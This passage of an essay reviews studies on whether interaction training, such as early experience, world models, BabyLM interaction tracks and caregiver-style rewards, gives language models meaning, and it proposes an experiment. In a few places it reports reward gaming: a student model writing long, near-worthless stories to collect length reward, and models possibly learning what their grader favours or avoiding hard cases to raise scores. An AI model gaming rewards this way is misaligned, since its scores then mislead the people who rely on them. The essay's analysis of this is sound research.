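One comparison shows that the results of actions matter, not just extra practice in reasoning. When the model wrote explanations of the expert's actions without trying any alternatives, its success at online shopping fell from 47.3% to 25.0%. Self-reflection, in which the explanations drew on what had actually happened, raised it to 58.2%. Presumably, a model that has never seen the results of the alternatives makes them up.

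Zhang and colleagues then added reinforcement learning in three of the environments. Models with early experience finished with the highest scores. A model that went straight to reinforcement learning, without expert recordings, scored lowest in all three and trained erratically. This gives Patel limited support, because every model in the study had already learned from a huge amount of text. The result shows that demonstrations help such a model, but the study didn't test an agent that starts with neither text nor demonstrations.

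Premise 4 has a further problem. The recordings of the model's own actions can be up to ten times as large as the expert's, so the model with early experience has seen far more of each environment. It has also seen what follows from bad choices, which the imitator has not. Either difference could explain the improvement, regardless of who made the choices. A second model could learn from the first one's mistakes, as a reader can learn from a traveller's complaint about an airline.

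### A language model as the world

A language world model takes the website's place, which goes further than predicting a page as an exercise. It receives a description of the environment, the history so far and an agent's latest action, and predicts what the real environment would have returned. Zhu distinguishes these models, which predict how an environment responds to an action, from passive ones, which only learn what usually comes next.

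Long, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, used only records to build a model that predicts a computer's responses. In their example, an agent deletes a file called report.txt, and the computer may print nothing. When the agent tries to read the file several turns later, the model should return an error message. The printed output doesn't show the deletion, so the model has to infer from the command that the file is gone, and remember it. In Moens and Steedman's terms, it has to represent the consequent state of deleting.

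Trace2Env turns recordings of other agents at work into a reference book about the environment. The book contains the possible actions, examples of what followed them, and rules that seem to hold across cases, each listed with the recordings that support it. When an agent acts, a language model consults the book, works out what should change and proposes a response. Separate software checks the proposal and keeps a list of what is currently true, so that a deleted file, for example, stays deleted.

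Long and colleagues tested Trace2Env on nine environments, including a command line, Android phones, websites and two text games. Another model, GPT-5.2, graded the predicted responses, and Trace2Env did better than ordinary prompting on all five criteria, including factual accuracy and consistency. In the text games, actions that an agent chose inside the simulation also worked more often when the researchers replayed them in the real game.

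The language model's parameters stay fixed, so it doesn't learn the environment by acting in it. All its information about the environment comes from what others did there. This fits the earlier finding that a network can learn a strategy for experimenting from an expert's records. The models that run such systems may have had interaction training elsewhere, so this isn't a clean test of text-only training. But it shows that writing can preserve a good deal of knowledge about the consequences of actions.

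### What happens to the language

None of these tests measures whether a model knows that someone who was booking a flight may not have booked one. A model could get better at booking flights without any change in how it interprets sentences about booking them.

The BabyLM challenge comes closer to testing language. It is an annual contest to train the best model on no more than 100 million words, roughly what a child might hear by age thirteen. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes a new track for models that learn by interaction. A small student model could write text and get corrections or marks from a larger teacher model, but it had no access to the teacher's parameters or probabilities. The student could take in at most 100 million words, including the teacher's, and write at most 100 million of its own.

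Scores were generally lower in this track than in the text-only one. The fairest comparison is among models with the same design, GPT-2 Small:

| Training | Language tasks | Likeness to people |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 55.4 | 17.1 |
| Text plus a teacher's corrections | 54.1 | 20.4 |
| Text plus marks for storytelling | 54.4 | 20.8 |

The last column combines measures such as whether the words a model gives low probability are the ones people read slowly, and whether it learns words in the same order as children. Interaction seems to have improved this combined score slightly and lowered the score on the language tasks by about a point. Changing the model's design had a larger effect. The best text-only baseline, GPT-BERT, scored 63.0 on the language tasks without a teacher.

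*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced that the 2026 contest would have no separate interaction track, because there had been too few entries and none had outperformed the text-only models. Participants could still use a teacher within the main tracks. *Qwenfant* (Edman and Fraser, 2026) describes an entry to the new multilingual track that was in first place at the time. Edman and Fraser raised its score 11 points above their baseline by changing how the model learned from text: they used a larger model, a vocabulary of single characters, and text that another language model had summarized and translated.

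### A million words of storytelling

The winner of the 2025 interaction track is worth a closer look, because its one clear gain on the standard tests concerns what actions leave behind. Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Once Upon a Time*, first trained a small model on text. They then had it finish a story that began "Once upon a time, in a faraway land", over and over, 331,200 times. A teacher model marked each story from 0 to 3 for readability, coherence and creativity. The reward was

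R = (1 / 1.4) × (total marks / 9 + 0.4 × length / maximum length)

with a further term that kept the student from drifting too far from its earlier self. A full-length story with top marks earns 1. A full-length story with no marks at all still earns 0.29, and one weakly trained student did settle for this, producing long stories that the teacher rated close to zero.

The best-trained student improved from 30.3% to 33.1% on entity tracking. In this test, the model reads about people moving things in and out of numbered boxes, then picks the contents of one box from five options, so guessing would give 20%. Mayer Martins and colleagues suggest that writing a coherent story requires keeping track of characters and objects. This is plausible, since a character who has sold his cow can't milk her later in the story. Most of the other language scores hardly moved, and the score on a group of tasks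 that require further training fell by 0.7 points.

A rise of 2.8 points is small compared with the effect that changing the training text can have. In *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (2026), small models trained on 10 million words of Britannica scored 22 points higher on entity tracking than otherwise identical models trained on the standard BabyLM text. The gap was 17 points when the researchers repeated the comparison.

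Mayer Martins and colleagues also report that one million words of interactive training improved storytelling as much as 410 million more words of ordinary text. But the teacher that measured this improvement had also scored the model during training, so the result may partly reflect the model learning what that teacher scores highly.

In *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025) trained a small model only on transcripts of children talking with adults. It did much worse on grammar than a model trained on the usual mixture (56% against 72% on one standard test), but it was better at telling a child's real reply from a random one (64% against 58%).

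Padovani and colleagues then tried to improve the model in two ways. First, they trained it on recorded pairs of real and random replies to prefer the real ones, and its score on the reply test rose to 68%. Then they had the model write its own replies and rewarded it for them. They tried four different rewards, and the score fell slightly with each, to between 61% and 64%. Training on recorded replies therefore worked better than training on the model's own, but the comparison favors the recordings because the test used the same kind of pairs.

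The four rewards also had very different effects on entity tracking, where the model scored 31% before training on interaction. Its score fell to 16%, below chance, when it was rewarded for using the same words as a teacher, and rose to 36% when the reward was based on a language model's judgment of how well the reply fitted. Changing the reward was enough to turn a gain into a large loss, whereas under Premise 4, interaction is one thing that either supplies missing meaning or doesn't.

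In *Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development*, Salhan, Gu and colleagues (2025) had a teacher rewrite a small model's contributions to a conversation and trained the model to prefer the rewritten versions. Its replies became more grammatical and more coherent. An earlier BabyLM model, asked what it liked to do in summer, had given the incoherent reply that "the months are hotter and colder". Adapting the teacher to the student's level added little, and models that had read fewer than 100 million words struggled to keep up the conversation. Similarly, in the storytelling study, the student that had read the least wrote longer stories after training but improved very little in other ways.

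### How parents respond

Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi (2026), in *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?*, used feedback modelled on the reactions of real parents, which are not much like a teacher's marks out of three. They trained small models on up to 10 million words of speech addressed to children. They then used transcripts to build programs that predict how a parent would react to a given sentence, and used the predicted reactions as rewards.

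The table shows how four kinds of reaction changed the share of grammatical sentences among those the models produced, in percentage points.

| Rewarded reaction | After 1 million words | After 10 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Reusing the child's sentence pattern ("I eat" – "Mommy eats too") | +7.7 | +6.0 |
| Showing whether the child was understood ("yeah", "huh?") | +3.3 | +2.4 |
| Staying on the child's topic | −9.2 | −6.1 |
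| Responding warmly ("that's amazing!") | −3.8 | −3.1 |

The loss in the third row probably arises because parents often repeat a child's faulty sentence in corrected form. These corrections stay very close to the topic, so a reward for staying on topic may encourage faulty sentences.

None of the four rewards reliably improved the models on the other kind of test, which checks whether a model gives a higher probability to a correct sentence than to a nearly identical incorrect one. An artificial reward aimed directly at grammar improved results on both kinds of test, so the method can work in principle. Liu and colleagues discuss whether a model has learned any grammar if it produces better sentences but is no better at telling correct sentences from incorrect ones. It may have only learned to stick to sentences it can manage. They think it is too early to decide, since the standard tests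 cover only some of the mistakes that children make.

This matters for premise 4 because success at a task is also a kind of production. A model rewarded for finished bookings may learn to avoid the situations it misunderstands rather than learn to understand them, and its score will go up in either case.

The interaction in these studies is all conversation, and none of the student models can handle objects. In 2023 Jiannan Xiang and colleagues used a household simulator in which a character can open cupboards and carry things between rooms. They trained language models on text records of what happened, and the models got better at tasks such as planning household jobs and keeping track of objects. The language models didn't choose any of the recorded actions. A planning program chose some, and the rest were random. People often cite this result when they argue for giving models experience,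 but it is better evidence for learning from records of actions than for learning by acting.

### Games without instructions

Models have quickly become much better at acting. ARC-AGI-3 is a test that places a system in small interactive environments without instructions, so it has to act to find out what its actions do and what counts as winning. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and frontier models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quoted that month.

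Interaction training may well have contributed a lot to this rise, which would support premise 4, but we can't tell from the scores how much. The models that developers released between March and November can differ at once in size, training text, how long they reason before acting, and how they learned from rewards. The software around the model also affects the score. Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, which is 30 points higher than in its other test, with no further training in between.

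The games also contain hardly any language. A system can discover that a blue square opens a gate without having a word for opening, and it may fail to discover this even if it has learned what "open" means.

### A fairer test

The obvious experiment would follow the kittens in the carousel. One model acts, and an identical copy gets a log of everything the first one did and saw. But with language models, this experiment has a known result. If both copies start with the same parameters and train on the same log, in the same order and with the same loss, they finish with the same parameters. Training is arithmetic on those numbers, and who chose the action doesn't enter into it. The same goes for reinforcement learning, if the log includes the rewards. (The passenger kitten was different, since its legs weren't doing the walking.)

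Acting can therefore change a language model in only two ways. The model may get different data, because its choices lead it to its own mistakes and not to somebody else's. Or its developers may use a different training rule for its own actions. A useful experiment has to keep these apart, with the same starting model and the same number of tokens in every group:

| Group | Who chooses the actions | What the model learns |
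|---|---|---|
| Own actions | The model itself, as it learns | To predict results |
| Borrowed actions | Another learner, with different starting parameters | To predict results |
| Expert actions | Skilled people | To predict results |
| Rewarded actions | The model itself | To earn rewards |
| Reading | Nobody | To predict ordinary text |

The second group is the most important because its log contains as many failures as the first group's, but another learner made them. Early experience differs from imitation both in including failures and in using the learner's own actions, so Zhang and colleagues' results can't separate the effects of these two differences.

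Words such as "try", "until" and "was crossing" should appear equally often in every group's training text, or the experiment will measure vocabulary. The starting model should still make mistakes about these words, like the models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that wrongly treated the carpenter's gazebo as finished. Changing the text alone can move a score by 20 points, so the researchers would have to repeat the whole experiment several times with different logs.

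Researchers might train the models in kitchens and on websites, then ask them questions about a harbor. Two boats leave the quay on the same course, and both engines fail halfway. One skipper intended to go to the island, and the other only wanted to pick up a net. Which of them was crossing to the island? Did either of them try to reach it? Did the first skipper manage to? If she waited until the tide turned and then set off, which came first, the turn of the tide or her departure? The researchers should ask people the same questions, since native speakers don't always agree with textbooks about which actions were finished.

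There should also be questions about events without an agent, such as a tank that was filling when a pipe burst. Interaction might improve a model's answers about everything, simply because it has seen more things happen. If acting supplies agentive meaning in particular, the advantage of own actions over borrowed ones should be greater for skippers than for tanks:

effect = (own − borrowed, on questions about agents) − (own − borrowed, on questions about physical events)

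Suppose the model that learned from its own actions answers 80% of the questions about agents correctly and the borrower answers 72%, while on physical events they score 85% and 84%. The gap is 8 points for agents and 1 point for physical events, so the effect is 7 points. With a thousand questions of each kind, chance could easily produce an effect of about 5 points, so the experiment would still need repeating.

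A clear effect of that size would be the first good evidence for premise 4 as a claim about meaning, though better-chosen logs of others' actions could still produce the same effect. If models learned equally well from their own actions and from records of others' actions, and better from either than from plain reading, they would need fuller records of what people try and what happens as a result, but they would not need to act themselves. TicToc's models are a small example, since they learned from recorded conversations when to check for fresh information. If plain reading worked as well as the other two, interaction training would still be useful for teaching models to carry out tasks such as booking flights.
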